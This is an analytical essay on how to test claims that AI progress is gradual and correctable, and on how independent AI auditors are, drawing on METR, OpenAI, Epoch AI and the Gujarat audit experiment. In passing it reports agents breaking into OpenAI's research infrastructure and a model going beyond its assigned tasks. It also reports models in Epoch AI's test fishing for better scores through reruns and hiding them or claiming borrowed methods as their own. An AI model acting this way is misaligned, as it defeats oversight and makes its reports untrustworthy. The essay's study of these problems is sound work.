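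All six faults that METR found in the two Risk Reports made the reports more reassuring. In February, Anthropic gave staff no survey answer lower than "below 50 percent", framed the survey as a way to rule out a danger, followed up only with people who gave high answers, and counted a missing answer as a no. It also left the word "modest" out of its description of the improvements that staff had considered, which made the result sound stronger. In August, it described an estimate of almost 2 as less than 2. If the faults were independent and each was equally likely to make the reports more or less reassuring, the chance that all six would make them more reassuring would be 1 in 64.

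That figure overstates the evidence, because five of the six faults concern one survey, which the same few people may have designed. METR was also checking whether a claim of low risk held up, so it was mainly looking for mistakes that made the risk seem too low and would have been less likely to report any that exaggerated the risk.

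## Evidence that would show progress is gradual and correctable

METR found problems in Anthropic's reports by comparing what the company wrote with what it knew. But a company can report honestly and still be wrong about the future, so the forecast itself needs testing. Anyone testing it should decide beforehand which measurements would support gradual, correctable progress and which would count against it. Otherwise, almost any result can seem to fit the forecast. For example, someone could describe a doubling of speed as "smooth", or a break-in by a company's own AI agents as a useful lesson.

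The table covers the four parts of the claim: no jumps, slow, visible and correctable.

| Part | Measure | Who can take it | Reading that would favour gradual progress | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | Forecasts of a new model's scores, made before training ends | The developer, or outsiders who know the training plans | Most scores fall within the forecast range | Averages hide a jump in one dangerous ability |
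| Slow | Slope of a capability index, with unreleased models included | The developer, or outsiders with access | The slope returns to its level before October 2025 for a year | Index points may not be equal steps |
| Slow | Task time horizon | METR and similar testers, for public models | The doubling time lengthens | Few tasks are long enough for the best models |
| Slow | Share of research done by AI | The developer | The share levels off, and people still make the main decisions | It counts effort, not results |
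| Slow | Tests of original research | Anyone with chips and access to the models | Successive models stay far below good human work | Newer models may have read the answer |
| Slow | Experiments on bottlenecks | The developer | Extra AI labour adds little progress | The company may later remove the bottleneck |
| Visible | Time from staff's first use of a model to outside tests | The developer's records | A few weeks, and not growing | Outsiders may get a weaker version |
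| Correctable | Time to find and repair a fault, against the time between model generations | The developer's incident records and outside reports | Even the slowest repairs finish well before the next model | Faults that nobody finds are missing |
| Any | Dated forecasts, scored afterwards | Anyone | People who expected gradual progress score better | One or two events say little about skill |

### Capability indices

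The slope of a capability index shows how fast models' scores are rising. The calculation has to include unreleased models, as METR's did for Anthropic, because a company's staff may use a model for weeks or months before outsiders can test it.

The shape of a trend in AI capability can depend on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale has points that always represent the same improvement. If four yearly models score 100, 110, 120 and 140, progress seems to double in the last year. Another scale that ranks the models in the same order might give them 100, 110, 120 and 130, and the acceleration would disappear. This problem weakens a claim that progress is accelerating, and it equally weakens a developer's claim that a straight line proves nothing has changed.

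An index also depends on the kinds of tasks it includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another benchmark, on which models work without outside tools, but it had too little early data to rule it out.

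High scores do not guarantee good work in an ordinary job either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Time horizons near their limit

METR's time horizons use the time a skilled person needs for a task, which avoids abstract units. But METR has been running out of tasks that are long enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but not how long.

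*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The horizon had therefore barely grown if the true figure was 5.3 hours, but had doubled about every three weeks if it was 66. A developer could truthfully cite this measurement as consistent with either almost no growth or explosive growth.

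On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It covers public models, so it can't show the capabilities of models that companies use only internally. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

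The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

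METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a source of error that ErnestScribbler could not test. If the people timed on the ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 20 hours for the longer tasks. A model that progressed from the one-hour tasks to the ten-hour tasks would then have gone through 4.3 doublings instead of 3.3, and the true doubling time would be 23 percent shorter than the published one.

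Each doubling of the time horizon may not reflect an equal gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate through both ranges, ability would have grown faster in the second.

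A lengthening doubling time would support the gradual view, provided that METR had enough long tasks to measure it. Results that level off because the best models can already complete nearly every task in the test would not be evidence of gradual progress.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculated this by dividing its AI agents' total running time into eight-hour days. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

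The 3.1 figure measures effort, so an agent that fails for eight hours adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked. OpenAI had warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its individual measures. The company also repeated the figure in *The work now within reach*, a post about what customers gain by spending more on AI, so the figure also serves as advertising.

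OpenAI's other figures give a better idea of what the agents do. The company sorted their output using Epoch AI's list of research activities. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one. OpenAI found that agents were doing more in every broad category than in January, but that high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. The planning figure can mislead because OpenAI measured output by the amount of text, and a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence but matter more than ten thousand lines of code.

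OpenAI published new figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of training-run checks but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

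These figures would be evidence of gradual progress if the agents' share of the work stopped growing, or if it kept growing while people still made most of the decisions that determine the results. OpenAI's 2026 figures fit the second case better, but they cover less than a year.

### Tests of original research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can invent something new. Epoch AI chose a training method that humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper about this method, each had to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. They could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips but had no internet access.

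On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. However, its method slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that the model copied. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. If chance moves each score by about one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. Fable 5's working notes described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns.

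Inventing a method was only part of the models' difficulty. Claude Fable 5 did not fully match the human paper's results even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Neither did GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work and had probably been trained on the paper.

One failure on one invention is limited evidence. Epoch AI compared the models with a human project that had succeeded, and most human projects don't produce anything that good. If one attempt in twenty by able researchers succeeds, an equally able AI would also fail 95 percent of the time. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same assignment and computing budget. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

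The blog post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It criticizes recent speculation about imminent recursive self-improvement for relying on tests limited to narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

Progress on original research can be slow while the other measures rise quickly, because companies can improve their models by testing ideas they already have. Suppose a company has 60 untested ideas, its researchers think of 2 new ones a month, and it can test 3 a month. Its backlog will last five years. If AI lets it test 12 a month, its models will improve four times as fast, but the backlog will be gone in six months. After that it can test only the 2 new ideas that people produce each month, fewer than the 3 it tested before AI helped.

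A company halfway through those six months would see a steeply rising index, busy agents and poor scores on original research, which roughly matches the situation in late 2026. If original research stays difficult for AI, the index should eventually flatten. If AI starts producing good ideas too, fast progress will continue after the backlog runs out. Scores on original research are therefore among the most useful early signs of which is happening.

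### What a demonstrated bottleneck would look like

People who expect gradual progress often say that something other than AI labour will limit research. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, think the debate over an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. The evidence would differ depending on whether the limit was computing power, experiments or research judgement.

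To test whether computing power limits progress, a company could divide its research teams at random and give half of them enough extra agents to do four times as much work, without giving any team more chips. If work and chips matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of the work, those teams should make twice as much progress as the others. If research needs work and chips in fixed proportions, they should make almost no more progress than the others. The company would need to count improvements that survive in its main models, rather than code or small experiments, which agents can easily produce in greater numbers.

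If progress is limited by how fast experiments can be run, AI will prepare them faster and the queue of finished proposals will grow, but the time from having an idea to knowing whether it works will stay about the same. Experiments could become the limit if small trials stopped predicting what works in large models, because researchers would then have to wait for full training runs.

If judgement limits progress, results will arrive sooner but a smaller share of them will be useful. A company that used to run 300 experiments a month and adopt 15 improvements might run 900 and still adopt 15. OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but it did not report what share of them led to adopted improvements, and it noted that its computing power had also grown significantly.

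Events at OpenAI in August show why an accidental test can fail. The company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to them fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Researchers used those chips for other work, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, but an outsider who saw only the Astra figures might have concluded that research was running short of computing power.

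According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of that evidence, so readers can't tell how hard METR looked or what it would have counted as a limit. A limit may also appear only when AI more than doubles the speed of research. Those who predict a bottleneck should say at what speed-up they expect it to appear.

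Some limits would hold only if companies respected them. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects progress will increasingly have to wait until people trust their ability to monitor AI. That would make progress more gradual, but a company under pressure from rivals could decide to go ahead anyway, whereas it couldn't simply ignore a shortage of chips.

### Repair times and the next model

Nobody can predict when the next dangerous step will come, so a practical test of whether progress is correctable is to compare how long problems take to fix with the time between model generations. The test is imperfect because a new model may add little danger or a great deal.

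OpenAI's July break-in is one of the few cases with usable dates. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down part of its training system on 20 July and later restored it with heavy restrictions. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and on 7 August it added more restrictions after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. GPT-5.6 became publicly available on 9 July, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *GPT-5.6背后最恐怖的真相，AI已经开始自我进化了* (2026), and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. By these dates, the main response took about 18 days, or about a third of the eight weeks between the two releases.

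That is less reassuring than it looks, because the dates of public releases can hide how soon staff start using the next model. Willison (2026), in a note on *Research acceleration*, points out that OpenAI's spending on agents per researcher rose steeply from late July. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff were already using the next model before OpenAI had finished responding to the fault. The 18 days also leave out the time between the break-in and its discovery, which should be counted.

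They also do not show that OpenAI fixed the fault itself. The company made its research environment more secure and extended its monitoring, which are sensible ways to contain misbehaving agents. But in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had reportedly gone beyond its assigned tasks, so the underlying tendency may have remained. Kahn reports that, around the same time, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

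A second case comes from Epoch AI's research test, where GPT-5.6 Sol presented borrowed methods as largely its own, and GPT-6 Astra later based its entry on the human invention without mentioning it. This shows that a fault can carry over into the next generation, but not that a repair failed, because OpenAI may not have known about the problem in time to work on it.

A company that wanted to prove its faults were correctable could publish a log with four dates for each serious fault: when it began, when someone noticed it, when the company repaired it, and when a later test confirmed the repair worked. The log would have to include faults that are still open. If a company repairs eight faults in an average of two weeks and has two others open after six months, the two-week average will look excellent but leave out the most worrying faults.

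Oversight and evaluation are also becoming less reliable, so a shorter list of known faults may only mean that people are missing more of them. Suppose one model has 40 serious faults and testers find 80 percent of them, or 32. If the next model has 60 and testers find only 40 percent, or 24, the published list gets shorter even though the model has more faults.

Biologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and testers can borrow it. Two teams search for faults separately. If one finds 30, the other finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

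30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

The teams have found 42 different faults between them, so about 18 probably remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams use similar methods, because they tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same difficult ones. Even a rough estimate would help people judge whether a falling count is good news.

AI progress is correctable only if developers repair every fault that could do irreversible harm before the harm occurs, so a good average repair time is not enough. The published cases are too few and too poorly dated to show that any developer meets this standard.

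### Scoring dated forecasts

A forecast is useful as a test if it has a date, a probability and a result that someone can check, as in "There is an 80 percent chance that this index will rise by less than 20 points in 2027." A forecast like "Progress will be manageable" has none of these.

The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If one forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance and another gives it 55 percent, they score 0.64 and 0.20 if it happens, and 0.04 and 0.30 if it doesn't. A poor forecaster can score better on one event by luck, so comparing their skill requires many predictions.

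Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough for AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon by August. That did not happen. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, but he saw no very large jumps despite much bigger training runs.

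Cotra made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she considered that forecast much too conservative. Someone could make the gradual view look consistently right by citing only Greenblatt's result, or the rapid view by citing only Cotra's.

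OpenAI also makes dated predictions. It aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced that month that it had succeeded. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dates make these predictions easier to check, but OpenAI declared success by its own measurements. To count as a test, the 2028 target needs a definition that the company can't adjust once it sees the results.

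People who disagree can make better tests together than separately, because each will object to a question that favours the other. They should first find an observation on which their predictions differ. Suppose one side gives a 70 percent chance that the speed-up at a company will exceed three by the end of 2027, and the other gives 35 percent. If it does, a listener who had considered the two views equally plausible should now give the first a probability of about 67 percent, because the result was twice as likely on that view. If both sides had given 60 percent, the listener would learn nothing from the result about which of them was right.

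### Where informed forecasters stood in November 2026

A published conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo comes close to this kind of joint work. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than a 50 percent chance, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

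Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far recursive self-improvement can go with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect, for example, ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks that AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027 and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

They also made predictions that people can check sooner. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. If the superintelligence Kokotajlo forecast hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be some evidence against his view, but he gave only slightly better than even odds on the research automation that leads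 to it.

Christiano, whose measure of slow takeoff appears at the start, was more alarmed about the near term. In *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He had just joined OpenAI's board, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. He also called for developers to pause further improvements to their algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Such a pause would be costly for OpenAI, so it is less likely that his forecast was simply promotion.

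These forecasts cover different periods. If Kokotajlo's risk were 50 percent and spread evenly over the 25 months to the end of 2028, it would be about 28 percent for the first year, and Erdil's would be about 10 percent. By this rough conversion, Christiano's estimate is close to Kokotajlo's, though Christiano's is conditional on no slowdown.

None of the three is fully independent of the industry. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, Christiano now helps to oversee OpenAI, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI and became known for predicting a rapid takeoff. Their forecasts may also share evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people, including Christiano and Kokotajlo's group, revising their views in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Anyone who has already accounted for that report shouldn't count each revision as new evidence that progress is speeding up.

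## Making the checker independent

Developers hold most of the measurements that would test a forecast of gradual progress, so someone usually has to go inside the company and check. But a checker can pick up the company's bias even if it belongs to a separate organisation and everyone there is honest. Five questions help to show how likely that is:

1. Who chooses the checker, and who can dismiss it?
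2. Who pays?
3. What may the checker see?
4. Who may cut the report?
5. Where do the checker's staff work next?

Letting a company choose its own checker can bias the result even if every checker is honest. Suppose a company's progress has doubled in speed, and five checkers would each estimate the speed-up with a random error of 0.4. If the company wants a low figure and correctly guesses who would produce it, it will hire a checker who reports about 1.5. A company about to sell shares might prefer the one who reports about 2.5.

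The other questions cover what happens after the hiring. A checker whose income depends on the company risks losing that income by annoying it. If the company decides what the checker sees, even a perfect analysis may rest on a flattering sample. If the company can cut findings from the report, readers may never learn the worst ones. A checker who hopes to work for the company later also has a reason to judge it leniently.

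### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants had been required to send the regulator a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

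Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen but not where.
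- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of readings for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were.

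| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme half percent of readings are capped.

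Because the assignment was random, the result can't be explained by cleaner plants choosing stricter auditors. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones. Every treated plant got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

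Even if the engineers repeat only a fifth of an auditor's readings, there is an 89 percent chance that they will repeat at least one of ten invented readings.

The experiment only partly applies to AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the methods METR chose, so a second team could honestly reach a different figure. The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants, and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. AI developers face no similar penalty for misreporting how fast their research is going.

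### Auditors who believe their clients

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known what they were doing, but financial auditors often go wrong without meaning to. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) traces many of the profession's problems to the way companies hire, pay and sometimes fire their own auditors. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the result "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). They theorise that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

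Small concessions can produce this. Suppose an auditor lets a client's valuation of its property grow 3 percent too fast each year, because each year's figure is arguable. After five years the property is overvalued by about 16 percent. Correcting it would mean admitting five earlier mistakes, so it is more comfortable for the auditor to conclude that the valuation was reasonable all along.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on whether people with a conflict of interest believe what they say. Participants with a tie to one side gave biased assessments in public. Their private assessments leaned the same way, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective, so they had apparently convinced themselves.

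In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the American securities regulator, Bazerman complained that people usually define the problem as deliberate wrongdoing and then expect appeals to conscience or threats of punishment to solve it. He also noted that some of the largest audit firms earned up to 70 percent of their revenue from services such as consulting, often for clients they also audited. Stricter accounting standards may not help much either. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that even a little ambiguity is enough to bias judgments.

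A critic named Nelson argued for trusting auditors and collecting more data before overhauling the profession. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson had a point, because nobody had yet tested a reform of this kind in the field. The Gujarat results have since supported the reformers, although those results mostly concern deliberate falsification. Bonuses and repeat readings may do little to correct auditors who believe their own numbers, but random assignment and central payment also weaken the relationship that makes auditors side with a client.

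Reform still rarely happens. Duflo and colleagues note that when Congress rewrote the rules in 2002, three former heads of the American securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR does well on financial independence. It is funded by donations and refuses them from employees of frontier developers. It took no money from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which Bot Mutiny says METR used mostly for data analysis. METR's supporters include philanthropists who worry about AI, and its stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. If its funding biases its judgment, the bias is probably towards alarm. But METR twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low, so any such bias can't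 be overwhelming.

METR depends on companies more for access than for money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced how it designed the project. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option", which would let a company drop out without the public hearing about it.

Publication terms vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic redact any part of their review or veto it entirely. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about their review, but it can't show how often a company uses such a veto, because blocked reviews aren't published.

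For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions, say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material, and freely state its main conclusions about risk. Without these terms, readers would not know that Anthropic cut most of the key evidence. But METR has to judge which omissions are important enough to mention, and it left some supporting details out of the *Frontier Risk Report* without specifically saying so.

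Anthropic went further in September, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto their conclusions.

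Working in the developer's building could let the checker see much more, including charts that nobody thought to offer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists METR's lack of unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models among the limits of the November assessment.

Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That is a sensible standard, but one of Anthropic's other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, is also its business partner. Bazerman's complaint about auditors who sell other services applies here.

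In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the October announcement, the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

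METR publicly told Anthropic in May that its evidence was inadequate, which partly answers the charge that METR is too close to the company. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to be providing meaningful oversight.

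### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An earlier dispute shows what can go wrong when outsiders don't know the terms. In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models could solve about 2 percent of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

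Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch AI was holding some back for its own tests. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself.

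The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

But OpenAI had paid for the test, seen most of the answers, run the test on its own model and restricted when the public could learn about the funding. A jump in the score from 2 to 25 percent was good advertising and looked like evidence of very fast progress. Readers who thought Epoch AI had no connection with OpenAI had no reason to discount the result.

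### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published these, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

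| By the end of | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping its promises |

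The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is also nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so companies have promised to meet its dates but are not legally required to.

The companies are to hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did under the old rules. They have only four weeks to do it, so they may well choose firms they already work with.

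### Rating the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who may cut the report | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Weak: the plant | Weak: the plant | Good: site visits, often not used properly | Fair: the regulator gets a copy, but the plant can shop for a kinder auditor | Not addressed |
| Gujarat, new rules | Strong: random draw | Strong: central fund | Strong: site visits and repeat readings | Good: the plant can't replace the auditor | Not addressed |
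| FrontierMath, 2024 | Weak: OpenAI commissioned it | Weak: OpenAI | Weak: OpenAI ran the o3 test | Weak: OpenAI restricted disclosure of its funding | Not addressed |
| METR's October review | Weak: needs Anthropic's agreement | Good: donors, with free model use | Weak: Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Weak: Anthropic had a veto | Fair: conflict-of-interest policy |
| METR's November assessment | Weak: needs Anthropic's agreement | Good: donors, with free model use | Fair: much internal data, but not the unreleased models | Fair: Anthropic redacts, METR may say so | Fair: conflict-of-interest policy |
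| METR staff inside Anthropic | Weak: needs Anthropic's agreement | Good: donors, with free model use | Strong: access like an employee's | Fair: some redactions, no veto | Fair: conflict-of-interest policy |
| Auditors under the accord | Weak: the company hires | Weak: presumably the company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

An auditor could verify everything in the White House timetable by reading documents and board minutes. Even a friendly auditor would probably get this right, because it is hard to make an honest mistake about whether a committee has met. But all six companies could pass the audit without anyone learning whether their research had sped up.

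To test a claim about the speed of AI progress, a checker needs scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and details of how the company's methods have improved. These are commercial secrets that rivals would want. The checker must be able to see them and to publish enough for others to judge the conclusion. Of the AI evaluators in the table, only METR's staff inside Anthropic come close to being able to do both, and even they may have to ask readers to trust them on the most important evidence.

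Safety audits also need something definite to check. Cotra worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is getting ahead of the science. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Until that changes, auditors may mostly certify that a company followed its own procedures.

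### What independence costs

A company can reasonably object that an outsider it doesn't trust will learn less. Anthropic opened its records and staff to METR after the two had already worked together. A government evaluator the company doesn't know might have to deal with a lawyer and get only the access the law requires. Many of the people who understand frontier training used to work for developers or have friends there, so a strict rule against personal ties could leave only evaluators who don't know what to ask. The EconoTimes article reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

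The Gujarat reform weakens the objection about expertise, because it made experienced auditors more honest without replacing them. It used firms that the regulator had already certified and changed the terms of their work. METR's staff could likewise apply their existing knowledge under a contract that Anthropic couldn't end.

The loss of access is more serious, and a law could prevent only part of it. It could force a company to hand over a document, but it couldn't make an engineer mention an odd result that nobody had written down. One solution is for a team with good relationships to work inside the company while a more distant team rechecks a sample of its findings. The Gujarat study did something similar, in that the readings were repeated by colleges that the plants could never hire.

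Another problem is that only a handful of organisations can assess frontier AI, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If there were only three evaluators, a company would have a one in three chance of drawing the same one the next year, and the two would soon know each other well.

### Proposed remedies

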